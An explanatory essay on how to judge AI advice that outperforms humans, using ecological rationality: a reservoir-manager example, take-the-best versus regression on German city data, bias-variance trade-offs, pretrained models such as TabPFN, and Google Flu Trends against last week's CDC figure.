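# Judging superhuman AI advice when decision quality depends on the environment

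## Decision rules, environments and the overseer's problem

Ecological rationality is the view that a decision rule is good or bad only relative to the environment where someone uses it. Psychologists and economists developed the idea to explain how people cope with limited time and knowledge, and why a rule of thumb sometimes predicts better than an elaborate statistical model. The idea also bears on how to judge advice from AI. AI systems now outperform the best human specialists on many measured tasks, and people who run hospitals, investment funds and public agencies have to decide whether to follow advice they could not have produced and cannot fully check.

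Suppose an engineer manages a reservoir above a town, and an AI system advises her to release a third of the water tonight. For ten years the system has forecast the river's inflow more accurately than any hydrologist. She cannot follow its reasoning, which draws on thousands of measurements, so she relies on its track record. But that record covers weekly inflow forecasts on one river, in the weather of those ten years, scored by average error. Tonight the system is recommending an action rather than forecasting inflow, a company finished a new dam upstream last spring, and a single flood matters far more to the town than average error.

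A *decision rule* is any procedure that turns information into a choice or a prediction. The AI system is one, and so is the old instruction to open the gates when the water reaches a painted mark. The *environment* is the set of situations in which people make and score decisions. It includes the regularities and noise in those situations, the available data, the pace of change, the other people acting in them and the measure of success. The new dam changed the manager's environment, although the system's code stayed the same.

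A *heuristic* is a decision rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, gives the example of a business that deletes customers from its list if they have bought nothing for nine months. Wübben and von Wangenheim compared this rule with a standard statistical model that used more of the purchase data, and the nine-month rule predicted future purchases more accurately. They used an *out-of-sample test*, which is a test on cases that were not used to build the rule. For the reservoir, this would mean building the forecaster on data up to one year and scoring it on the next year's floods. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, regard this insistence on prediction rather than a good fit to old data as one of the main contributions of research on ecological rationality.

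*Ground truth* is the correct answer or real outcome used to score advice. For an inflow forecast, it is available within days, once the gauges have measured the inflow. There is much less ground truth for the advice to open the gates, because nobody observes what would have happened with the gates shut. The manager is the *overseer*, the person who decides whether to accept, reject or investigate the recommendation. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems. For instance, two systems could argue opposite sides of the gate question, with the manager as judge.

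### Two blades

The image behind ecological rationality comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In *Invariants of Human Behavior*, Simon (1990) compared rational behaviour to the cut of a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the computing capacity of whoever faces it as the other. In *Bounding rationality to the world*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) concluded that nobody can judge whether a strategy is rational by examining the mind alone.

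One of their examples is about how tests are made. Psychologists had often found people overconfident, meaning surer of their answers than their success rate warranted. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting then drew questions at random from a natural environment, instead of selecting them as earlier experimenters had, and the overconfidence disappeared. Juslin, Winman and Olsson later confirmed the result in a review of more than a hundred studies. This finding about human judgment had therefore depended partly on how the questions were chosen, and the same may be true of results from hand-assembled AI benchmarks.

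Other people are part of the task environment too. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021) point out in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* that playing one's part in an equilibrium is the best choice only against opponents who also play theirs. The philosopher Kim Sterelny had argued that simple rules would break down in such competitive settings: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig and colleagues doubt that this is true in general, because opponents who are hard to predict add uncertainty, and simple rules tend to hold up comparatively well under uncertainty. Whichever view is right, an adviser's record on a river is little evidence of how it would do against people who respond to its moves.

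### Coherence and success

One way to judge a decision rule is to ask whether its outputs fit together. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this standard its best-known form. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, laid down axioms for choosing among acts. They rule out, for example, preferring *f* to *g*, *g* to *h*, and *h* to *f*. Savage wanted the axioms chiefly to police his own decisions for consistency, and he wrote that finding such a circle in his preferences made him as uncomfortable as finding a contradiction in his beliefs. Someone whose choices satisfy all the axioms behaves as if he attached a probability *p* to every state of the world *s* and a utility *u* to every consequence, and then picked the act with the highest expected utility:

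EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)), summed over all states *s*.

The axioms do not guarantee that *p* is accurate. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, imagines a roulette player, Alice, who feels lucky. Her bets are perfectly coherent but imply probabilities that differ from those of the wheel. By Savage's standard, her probabilities are as respectable as anyone's. Physicists, at least for now, put predictive success ahead of coherence. Binmore notes that they still use both quantum theory and relativity, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each predicts so well in its own domain.

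There is little evidence on how much incoherence harms people in practice. According to Gigerenzer, a literature search he did with Arkes and Hertwig found over a hundred studies of circular preferences but no case of anyone being continually exploited because of them. Of more than a thousand articles on preference reversals, only four had tested whether the reversals did any harm. Gigerenzer has a side in this dispute, and he concedes that missing evidence of harm does not prove that there is none. Berg and colleagues tested the question more directly by comparing the coherence and accuracy of 133 economists' beliefs about PSA screening, a blood test for prostate cancer. The correlation was about zero, and the most consistent economist held the most false beliefs.

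Psychologists in the rival heuristics-and-biases tradition, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded, have usually treated departures from logic and probability theory as errors. Their focus on coherence is useful to an overseer because she can check for it without knowing the correct answer. She can ask the system the gate question twice in different words, and if the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. She learns far less if they agree, because a system can be consistently wrong.

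### Small worlds and large ones

Savage confined his theory to what he called *small worlds*, in which the decision maker can list every possible state and every consequence of every act, without overlaps, and can decide in advance what to do in each case. He summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought it was ridiculous to apply the first proverb to a whole life, and beyond anyone's power to follow it even when planning a picnic or playing chess. His son, in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), reads the passage as a firm limit on the theory. Gigerenzer and Binmore read it the same way.

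The two examples fail for different reasons. Chess has fixed rules, but by Gigerenzer's figure it allows about 10^120 distinct games, more than any computer could search. With a picnic, the planner cannot write down everything that might happen. Gigerenzer connects this to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between *risk*, where people know the options and the probabilities, as with dice, and *uncertainty*, where they do not. Gigerenzer treats risk and small worlds as the same thing, which is a simplification. A bettor at a horse race can list every runner but has no objective probabilities, and Binmore gives racing as the usual example of what Savage's theory was for.

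Outside a small world, the best answer is no longer guaranteed, but skill is still possible. Machines play chess far better than any person, though none can enumerate the game. Chess engines, however, earned that reputation over huge numbers of games under fixed rules. The reservoir manager has a harder problem, because somebody had to decide which states of the river the system would consider, and the system may calculate flawlessly inside a model that omits the upstream dam. Savage admitted that he could offer no criteria for choosing a small world and left the choice to judgment and experience.

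### When a record teaches the right lesson

Experience is what most people rely on outside small worlds, and it is sometimes worth a great deal. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed intuitions, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying skilled ones in the field. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition and found that they mostly did not. They settled on two conditions:

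- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things that people can observe and what happens next.
- The expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

Neonatal nurses can meet both conditions. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who detected dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but who could not at first say how. Interviewers eventually drew out the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. An inability to explain a judgment is therefore not by itself a reason to reject it. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. An environment can still be regular without being certain, as in poker, where good players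 lose many hands.

Kahneman and Klein warn against taking confidence as a guide, because it often depends much more on how consistent the information is than on how good it is. They also found that experts do some tasks in their field better than others. Auditors who are reliable on accounts receivable may do much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, so a good record in one task is weak evidence of skill in a related one.

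Both conditions concern human intuition and apply only partly to machines. A learning system needs regularities as much as a nurse does, but it can train on more cases than a nurse would see in many lifetimes, and it can use cues too faint for people to notice. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies that compared clinicians with mechanical prediction, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The mechanical advantage came largely from consistency in environments with weak cues. Kahneman and Klein also concluded that forecasting long-run political events is impossible, because Philip Tetlock had found that experts did it no better than untrained newspaper readers. This inference looks shaky, because the experts' failure shows that people could not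 find the cues but is weaker evidence that no cues exist.

They were more cautious about using algorithms. A developer needs a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. They wanted people to keep supervising the algorithm because conditions might change, but noted that human operators grow passive and less vigilant once a machine is in charge.

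The psychologist Robin Hogarth asked when experience misleads. He called a learning environment *kind* if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and *wicked* if it is poor, misleading or absent. His example of a wicked environment, retold in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015), involves a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid before its symptoms were plain. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his forecasts always came true because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. Anyone who judged him by his record would have thought him an excellent diagnostician. To discover that he was spreading the disease, the hospital would have had to keep him away from some patients and compare their infection rate with that of the patients he examined.

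Hogarth and colleagues later distinguished between the setting in which a person learns and the target setting in which they apply the lesson. An environment is kind when the two match, apart from random error. They illustrated the possible mismatches with a personnel manager who has learned to trust a hiring test. An overseer who has learned to trust an AI adviser is in much the same position, and the last column below shows their scheme applied to the reservoir.

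| Learning setting and target setting | The hiring test | The reservoir adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (kind) | Scores predict performance perfectly | Past forecasts were exact and the river has not changed |
| Match apart from noise (kind) | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Forecasts miss by chance, about as much as before |
| Learning setting lacks part of the target (wicked) | The manager never hired low scorers, so never saw them work | The overseer knows results only for advice that she followed |
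| Target covers only part of the learning setting (wicked) | The best candidates have stopped applying, unknown to the manager | The record spans wet and dry years, and only dry ones now occur |
| Partial overlap, for systematic reasons (wicked) | New hires get excellent mentors, which inflates their performance | Staff put extra crews on every plan the system recommends |
| Nothing in common (wicked) | The manager goes by looks | The overseer goes by how fluent the explanation sounds |

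More data reduces only the noise. If the overseer's record shows only the advice she followed, ten more years of it would leave the same gap. Machine-learning researchers call a difference between the cases on which developers built or tested a system and the cases it now faces *distribution shift*. The table also includes mismatches that the overseer or her staff create.

The manager therefore has to work out how to assess advice from a system that seems to judge better than she does, when its record comes from one environment and her decision belongs to another. She also needs to know what "superhuman judgment" means. Calling a system *superhuman* normally implies that it does better than the best humans on a stated measure in a stated environment, but people often speak of "superhuman judgment" without stating either.

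An invented example shows why the omission matters. Suppose the AI system gives good advice in 80 per cent of ordinary weeks and 40 per cent of flood weeks, while the best human engineer does so in 70 per cent and 60 per cent. If nine weeks in ten are ordinary, the system wins by 76 per cent to 69. If half are ordinary, the engineer wins by 65 per cent to 60. The ranking reverses when the share of ordinary weeks drops below two thirds, though neither adviser has changed. If the system were better in both kinds of week, it would be the better adviser on this river whatever the mix. Formal definitions of superhuman performance have to deal with cases where the better adviser depends on the environment.

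## Comparing two cities: one reason against many

Deciding which of two German cities has more inhabitants is much easier than the reservoir problem, and researchers have used it to study how the better decision rule changes with the environment. The populations are public, so anyone can check the answers and compare the rules again with more or less data.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, asked how a person might judge whether Hamburg or Cologne is larger without knowing either population. The person could use other facts as cues, such as whether each city is a state capital or has a football team in the top division. A city with a top team is probably larger than one without. The standard statistical method for combining cues, *multiple regression*, uses past cases to estimate a weight for each cue and then adds up the weighted cues. The decision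 theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa had called going through considerations one at a time "naively simple" but reported no test of it, so Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran one.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Their rule, *take-the-best*, compares two cities on cues that have the value 1 if they suggest a larger city and 0 if they do not. It has three parts:

- **Search:** go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
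- **Stopping:** stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
- **Decision:** choose the city that has a 1 on that cue.

The *validity* of a cue is its success rate in past comparisons where it gave an answer:

*v*ᵢ = (correct inferences using cue *i*) / (possible inferences using cue *i*).

Pairs of cities with the same value on a cue do not count when calculating its validity. If 50 pairs differ on the football cue, and the city with the team is larger in 40 of them, its validity is 40/50, or 0.8. In the original version, a person who recognised only one of the two names chose that city straight away. Researchers comparing computer programs could leave this step out, since the programs had data on every city.

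*Tallying* gives every cue the same weight. It counts the cues in favour of each city and picks the city with more of them. Someone using it has to know which way each cue points, but not how well the cue predicts.

The two rules can give different answers. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) use the following pair of cities to illustrate how they coded their data. Suppose the cues are in order of validity.

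| Cue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| City B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Favours | – | A | B | B | – | – | B | – | A |

Take-the-best finds a tie on cue 1, moves to cue 2, chooses city A and stops. Tallying counts two cues for A (2 and 9) and three for B (3, 4 and 7), so it chooses B. Regression chooses A if the weights of cues 2 and 9 add up to more than those of cues 3, 4 and 7. If each weight is half the one before it, regression chooses A, because each weight is greater than the sum of all later weights. Psychologists call such weights *noncompensatory*. Martignon and Hoffrage proved that when the weights are noncompensatory and follow the same order as the validities, take-the-best and the weighted sum always make the same choice. With equal weights, the weighted sum always agrees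 with tallying. The rules therefore suit different environments, and nobody can tell from the table alone which is right about A and B.

### Twenty data sets

In the 1970s, psychologists found that equal weights, and even random ones, could predict almost as well as regression and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton recount in *Homo Heuristicus* that when Robin Dawes presented this at conferences, distinguished members of the audience told him it was "impossible". The early tests were flawed because researchers had fitted regression to one half of the data and scored it on the other half, but had not tested tallying the same way.

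Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They compared regression, tallying and take-the-best on 20 data sets, half of them from a regression textbook. The questions included which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate and which of two houses sold for more. They used *cross-validation*, an out-of-sample test that repeatedly splits the data, builds each rule on one part and scores it on the other.

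Regression was the most accurate of the three on the data used to build the rules. On new cases, take-the-best came first, tallying second and regression last, with gaps of a few percentage points on average. Regression had *overfitted*, matching accidents of the past data so closely that its predictions got worse. Take-the-best also looked up only 2.4 cues per decision on average, against 7.7 for the other two. Before showing such results in talks, Gigerenzer's group used to ask the audience to guess how take-the-best would do. Experienced decision theorists typically expected it to predict 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that it would win.

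Looking up fewer cues saves effort for a person searching memory, but this matters less for a machine because, as Chater and colleagues point out, a system that works in parallel can consult all the cues at once. The gain in accuracy is more relevant to AI advice, though the study's design limits it in two ways. The researchers split every measurement at the median into high or low, so regression could not use the difference between a house slightly above the median size and a mansion. The training and test cases also came from the same data sets, so the contests measured how well each rule coped with small samples, not with distribution shift. Separate evidence shows that simple rules have also won under changing conditions. For example, last week's figure predicted flu better than Google's model did.

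### A dispute about scoring

Regression can combine cues only by adding them up, so Chater and colleagues returned to the German cities to test whether take-the-best would beat four more flexible methods. A nearest-neighbour program found the most similar past comparison and copied its answer, and a related program took a weighted vote of many past comparisons. The third method was a small neural network with two hidden units. The fourth, C4.5, built a decision tree, which checks a series of cues and can check different ones depending on the earlier results.

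Pairing the 83 cities in both orders gave 83 × 82 = 6,806 comparisons. Chater and colleagues trained each method on some fraction of these and scored it on all 6,806, including the ones it had trained on. Take-the-best did best when the fraction was small and slightly worse than its rivals when the fraction was large. Chater and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether take-the-best is a plausible model of human thinking. They concluded that the city task does little to distinguish it from the alternatives, because so many methods do about equally well.

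Henry Brighton reanalysed the contest in 2006 and objected that the scores included comparisons the methods had trained on. Suppose that two methods train on 80 per cent of the comparisons. The first gets 90 per cent of the familiar comparisons and 70 per cent of the new ones right, while the second gets 78 and 75 per cent. The first method wins by 86 per cent to 77 on all comparisons but loses by 70 to 75 on the new ones. This distortion grows with the share of comparisons used for training, and take-the-best had fallen behind when that share was large. When Brighton used cross-validation, which scores methods only on new comparisons, take-the-best beat its rivals at every sample size on the city data.

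Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias*, report similar tests on house prices, the lifespans of mammals and the biodiversity of Galápagos islands. In all three, take-the-best beat nearest neighbour, C4.5 and another tree-building program for most sample sizes.

Brighton was right about the scoring for anyone who wants to know how a rule will handle new cases. Chater and colleagues report that Gigerenzer and Goldstein had already scored their original contest the same way, on the whole set of cities, including those used for training. A score that includes familiar cases can also be the right one for someone who will face the same cases again, since remembering them is useful.

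Chater and colleagues also cite simulations by Persson and Juslin in which *ridge regression*, a form of regression that keeps the weights close to zero, did better than take-the-best when data were scarce. Brighton's reanalysis does not overturn this result, and Brighton's published comparisons did not include ridge regression. So take-the-best had beaten several complex methods on small samples, but not every method that uses all the cues.

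### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain these results by dividing prediction error into parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose someone builds the same kind of model many times, each time from a different sample of past cases. *Bias* is the difference between the models' average prediction and the truth. This is not the "bias" of Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics-and-biases tradition. *Variance* measures how much the predictions differ from one sample to another. *Noise* is the randomness in the outcomes, which no model can remove.

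A biased method can have a lower total error than an unbiased one. Suppose the true average temperature on some date is 60 degrees. A simple method, fitted separately to three samples, predicts 57, 58 and 59. Its average is 58, so its squared bias is 4, and its variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.7. A flexible method predicts 54, 60 and 66. Its average is 60, so it has no bias, but its variance is (36 + 0 + 36)/3, or 24. Before noise, the simple method's total error is about 4.7 and the flexible method's is 24. A forecaster normally gets only one sample, so the flexible method's accuracy on average helps little.

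Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate this with London's daily temperatures in the year 2000. They took random samples of 30 days and fitted them with polynomials, which are curves made by adding up powers of the date. A degree-3 polynomial has four adjustable numbers and rises and falls smoothly over the year. A degree-12 polynomial has thirteen and also follows the month-to-month ups and downs. Each extra degree brought the curve closer to the sampled temperatures, but predictions for other days improved only up to degree 4 and then got worse.

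Nobody knows the true curve behind London's weather, so to separate bias from variance they invented a town whose temperatures followed a degree-3 polynomial, *h*(*x*), and added random measurement error. Suppose that *k* samples produce the curves *y*₁(*x*), …, *y*ₖ(*x*), and that *ȳ*(*x*) is their average. Then

bias² = Σₓ [*ȳ*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)]²

variance = Σₓ (1/*k*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ(*x*) − *ȳ*(*x*)]².

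Straight lines and degree-2 curves cannot take the shape of *h*, so they had bias whichever samples were drawn. From degree 3 upwards the bias was zero, but each extra degree added variance. As expected, degree 3 predicted best. More surprisingly, degree 2 predicted better than degree 10, even though a degree-10 curve could have matched *h* exactly.

### Why the ranking changes with the amount of data

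Variance shrinks as samples grow, because chance variations tend to cancel out in a large sample. Bias does not shrink this way. A *learning curve* plots a method's accuracy against the amount of data used to build it. The curves of a simple and a flexible method often cross, with the simple method more accurate while data are scarce and the flexible one overtaking it later. Comparing the methods at a single sample size gives only one point on each curve.

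In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love found that the more accurate method depended on the amount of training data in one of the original 20 data sets, which contained 22 houses and 10 cues. Take-the-best was better than regression at predicting which of two houses was more expensive after training on 20 comparisons, but regression was better after 100. However, the training and test comparisons involved the same 22 houses, and a flexible method can benefit from having seen a house before, even in a different pair. Regression might have needed more data to catch up if the test houses had been new.

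Take-the-best does not always win when data are scarce, either. To find out what its success depends on, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a "greedy" version that differs only in how it orders the cues. Ordinary take-the-best scores each cue on all the past pairs that differ on it, while the greedy version uses only the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided. The greedy version therefore accounts for overlap between cues, and mathematicians have proved that it fits known data better. In practice it also performs much like the decision trees and neural networks in the earlier contests, so it can stand in for them.

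Gigerenzer and Brighton tested both versions in two artificial environments:

- In the *binary* environment, the cues were unrelated to one another and their validity fell steeply from the first to the last. Take-the-best lost to the greedy version.
- In the *Guttman* environment, named after a type of psychological scale, every cue had a validity of 1, meaning that it was always right when it distinguished two objects. The cues differed only in how often they did so. Take-the-best won.

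The binary environment has noncompensatory cues, and earlier proofs had shown that take-the-best has no bias in this kind of environment. Take-the-best was unbiased there, but it still lost because its variance was higher. Differences in variance also explained nearly all of the gap in the Guttman environment. Knowing that a rule matches the structure of an environment is therefore not enough to determine whether it will predict better than a rival. That also depends on how stable each rule is when it learns from the available sample.

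The same reasoning explains why a rule can do well by ignoring real relationships between cues. The cues for German cities have correlations between −0.25 and 0.54, and the greedy version and the decision trees account for these relationships. With few cities to learn from, their estimates are so poor that ignoring the relationships works better.

For tallying, Einhorn and Hogarth worked out some conditions as early as 1975. It tends to do well against regression when

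- the outcome is hard to predict, so that the best weighted sum of the cues explains no more than half of the variation in it;
- there are ten or fewer past cases for each cue;
- the cues overlap, so that they carry much of the same information.

The house data, with about two houses per cue, easily meet the condition on sample size. The German cities, with 83 cities and nine cues, only just meet it. Overlap between cues can also help take-the-best, because the other cues add little after the best one. Someone can estimate all three conditions from past data before choosing a rule, although an estimate from a small sample may be poor.

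### Simple rules as extreme assumptions

Gigerenzer and Brighton concluded that people can predict better by ignoring information. Parpart and colleagues disagree, arguing that simple rules do well because they make good assumptions about the environment. In their view, a method that makes the same assumptions less strictly can do even better while using all the data.

Their argument starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights **w** that minimise

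‖**y** − **Xw**‖² + θ‖**w**‖².

Here **X** holds the cue values for past comparisons and **y** holds the outcomes. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the past data, and the second measures how large the weights are. If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ penalises large weights more, so they have to improve the fit by more to offset the penalty. In Bayesian statistics, the penalty is equivalent to a *prior*, an assumption about the weights made before seeing the data. This prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and a narrower curve is a stronger assumption that the weights are close to zero. If η is the width of the curve and σ² is the variance of the noise, then θ = σ²/η².

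Parpart and colleagues then added the assumption that someone already knows which way each cue points. As the prior becomes stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach 1 because the data have less influence on them. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter when comparing two objects, so at the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the method becomes tallying.

They derived take-the-best from a second model, in which the prior suppresses only what the data imply about relationships between the cues. This model is ordinary regression when there is no prior, but when the prior is infinitely strong, each cue's weight depends only on that cue's own record, as validity does. If the model then decides by its single strongest signal, it makes the same choices as take-the-best.

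This makes simple rules and regression two ends of a scale, and Parpart and colleagues tested the points in between on the same 20 data sets. They trained the tallying model on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons where the data allowed, and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits. It did best with a prior of intermediate strength on every data set at every sample size. The take-the-best model also did best at intermediate strengths on all 20. Parpart and colleagues concluded that "ignoring information is rarely, if ever optimal".

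One of their results also casts doubt on earlier findings that tallying beats regression. When both methods were given the direction of each cue in advance, regression beat tallying. Tallying's advantage returned when both had to learn the directions from the training data. Much of regression's trouble on small samples therefore seems to come from getting cue directions wrong, which can happen when several overlapping cues are fitted to a few cases. People often know the directions already, for example that an extra bedroom usually raises the price of a house. However, Parpart and colleagues took the directions from each full data set, including the test cases, and real users may be wrong about some of them.

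The intermediate priors also pose a practical difficulty. Parpart and colleagues identified the best strength from accuracy on the test comparisons, but someone with ten past comparisons would have to choose the strength in advance and could choose badly. Tallying doesn't require this choice. In Persson and Juslin's simulations, ridge regression beat take-the-best with little data, which suggests that the difficulty is manageable.

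On balance, Parpart and colleagues are right that the evidence does not show an advantage in ignoring information in itself. The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, because Gigerenzer and Brighton also cite ridge regression as a method that gains more from lower variance than it loses from added bias. Take-the-best and tallying are simple rules that remain good baselines for judging a more complex adviser. If an elaborate model cannot beat them on new cases, its users have little reason to accept the extra complexity.

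### Models that bring a prior from elsewhere

All the complex methods in the city contests learned only from the training comparisons. With a few dozen of those, they had little protection against chance patterns in the data. Many current AI systems first learn from a huge number of other tasks. This *pretraining* gives them a prior that nobody had to write down.

TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, works this way on tables of data. They pretrained a neural network on millions of artificial data sets. Given a new table with some outcomes missing, the network predicts them in one pass, with no further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it was more accurate than established methods such as boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. It is far more complex than any method in the city contests, yet it is most useful on small data sets, where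 complexity was expected to be a handicap.

Artificial pretraining tasks may not resemble real ones. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the tasks, assuming it had absorbed the patterns of everyday problems from its training text. For instance, it might propose predicting whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein, and then supply examples. They generated about 10,000 tasks that required predicting one quantity from another, and about 10,000 more that required sorting things into categories. They then trained a network to solve new tasks from a few examples.

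About 75 per cent of the relationships between quantities in the tasks were straight lines, and most of these sloped upward and passed close to zero. In the category tasks, only a few features usually mattered. Simple rules that rely on a few cues, each pointing in a fixed direction, are based on similar assumptions. The network had learned comparable assumptions from examples, and could depart from them when the data warranted it.

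The assumptions also made the network less accurate on some relationships. Jagadish and colleagues found that its average squared error was 0.53 on rising straight lines and 0.93 on falling ones. It was 0.89 on relationships that moved in one direction throughout and 1.53 on those that turned back. People show the same preferences, which the research aimed to model, and the network predicted human choices in 15 experiments better than several established psychological models did. A network can match human learning closely without being accurate, so the study is only indirect evidence about whether pretrained models beat simple rules. It does show that a pretrained model is better suited to some environments than to others. The no-free-lunch theorem states formally that no prior helps in every environment.

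These models considerably weaken the claim that complex models lose to simple ones when data are scarce. The claim still holds for flexible models trained from scratch on a small sample, as the 20 data sets showed. It fails as a general rule about large models, because a pretrained model has plenty of data and is short only of cases from the new environment. It is more useful to ask whether the model's earlier tasks resemble the new one. A direct contest between a language model and take-the-best would also need care, because a model asked about Hamburg and Cologne could recall their populations from its training text. That would repeat, on a larger scale, the mistake that Brighton found in the scoring.

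The reservoir manager might be offered a forecaster pretrained on thousands of rivers. If her river behaves like those, the forecaster could do well with data from only a handful of local floods. She could check by holding back some local floods and comparing its forecasts with those of a simple baseline, such as a rule based on yesterday's rainfall. But suppose she has only eight floods to hold back, and the forecaster beats the baseline on five of them. A forecaster no better than the baseline would do at least that well 36 per cent of the time. Pretraining is valuable to her because she has so little local data, but for the same reason it is hard to tell whether the pretraining fits her river.

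## Google Flu Trends against last week's figure

Flu forecasting provides a much longer version of the reservoir manager's test, which could cover only eight floods. Google published weekly estimates of flu in the United States for eight years, and researchers later compared them with a baseline anyone could compute.

Every Friday, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports what share of doctor visits in the previous week were for flu-like illness. Google Flu Trends was meant to estimate the current week's share from Google searches. Its engineers went through 50 million search queries, chose 45 variables and combined them in a weighted sum. They built the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, where its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together.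 Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

In 2009 the model missed the swine flu outbreak, and Google expanded it to about 160 variables. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50 per cent. The engineers asked whether their model was too simple, revised it in 2013 and again in 2014, and shut it down in 2015. Google never disclosed the search terms, so nobody outside the company could replicate the model.

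### The contest

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with the *recency heuristic*, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. If *o*ₜ is the CDC's figure for week *t*, the prediction is

*p*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁.

Using last week's figure as the forecast requires no parameters to be estimated from past data. The comparison with Google Flu Trends covers every week for which Google's estimates exist, from March 2007 to August 2015, and uses mean absolute error, the average size of the miss. It also includes a regression on last week's figure, with two parameters updated every week, and a seasonal rule that uses the figure from the same week a year earlier.

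| Method | Error on final CDC data | Error on initially published data |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's figure | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Two-parameter regression | about the same | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Same time last year | 0.73 | – |

The errors are in percentage points, so if the true share was 5 per cent, a prediction of 4.8 per cent would miss by 0.20. Even without the period before the first update in 2009, Google's error was twice the rule's, at 0.38 against 0.19, so swine flu alone does not explain why Google did worse.

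The second column of errors is fairer because it uses the first version of each CDC report, which is all a forecaster has on the day. The CDC revises its reports as late data arrive. With the first versions, the rule's errors were larger and the regression was slightly more accurate than the rule, but Google Flu Trends was still much less accurate than both.

The timing of the predictions also favoured the rule. The rule needs the CDC's Friday report, so its prediction for a week arrives when that week is nearly over. Google updated its estimates daily, but the comparison used only its final estimate for each week, presumably from the Saturday. On a Tuesday, the rule would have had to use the CDC figure from two weeks earlier, and the comparison did not test how well that works.

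### Stable and unstable worlds

Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. Google had trained its model on years when flu peaked in winter and faded in summer, so the model underestimated a virus that spread in summer. The relationship between searches and flu also changed over time, and the first two versions of the model became less accurate the longer they were in use. Finally, news reports about flu probably led healthy people to search for it out of curiosity. None of this affects a rule that bases each week's prediction only on the latest count.

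They connect the result to what they call the *unstable-world principle*: simple rules tend to do well when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways, and complex algorithms do well in stable situations, such as chess and face recognition. They also cite William Sherden's finding that economists beat simple rules at forecasting steady quantities such as government spending, but lost to them on volatile ones such as interest rates.

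The economist Jennifer Castle accepts that last week's figure beat Google but disputes the explanation. In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021), she argues that the recency rule won because it adapts to change, and that complex models can be built to adapt too. She reasons that when the average level of a series shifts without warning, a model tied to the old average will miss in the same direction every week until someone corrects it. The recency rule misses once, because from the next week its predictions start from the new level.

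The rule does worse in quiet periods because last week's random noise goes into this week's prediction. Castle notes that this doubles the variance of the error. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose flu visits scatter around a fixed average with a noise variance of 1, and one year the average jumps by 3.

- A model that knows the old average exactly has an expected squared error of 1 in a normal week and 1 + 3² = 10 in each week between the jump and its correction. If the correction takes *k* weeks, its total for the year is 52 + 9*k*.
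- The rule has an expected squared error of 2 every week, plus 9 in the week of the jump, for a total of 113.

The model does better than last week's figure if its owners correct it within six weeks, and worse if they take seven or more. This calculation does not depend on the model's number of parameters.

The seasonal rule's result supports Castle's side. The rule is as simple as the recency rule, since it also copies one old figure, but its error was almost twice Google's. The two methods that did well both used last week's official count. Google's original model used searches instead, so the methods differed in their sources of information as well as their complexity.

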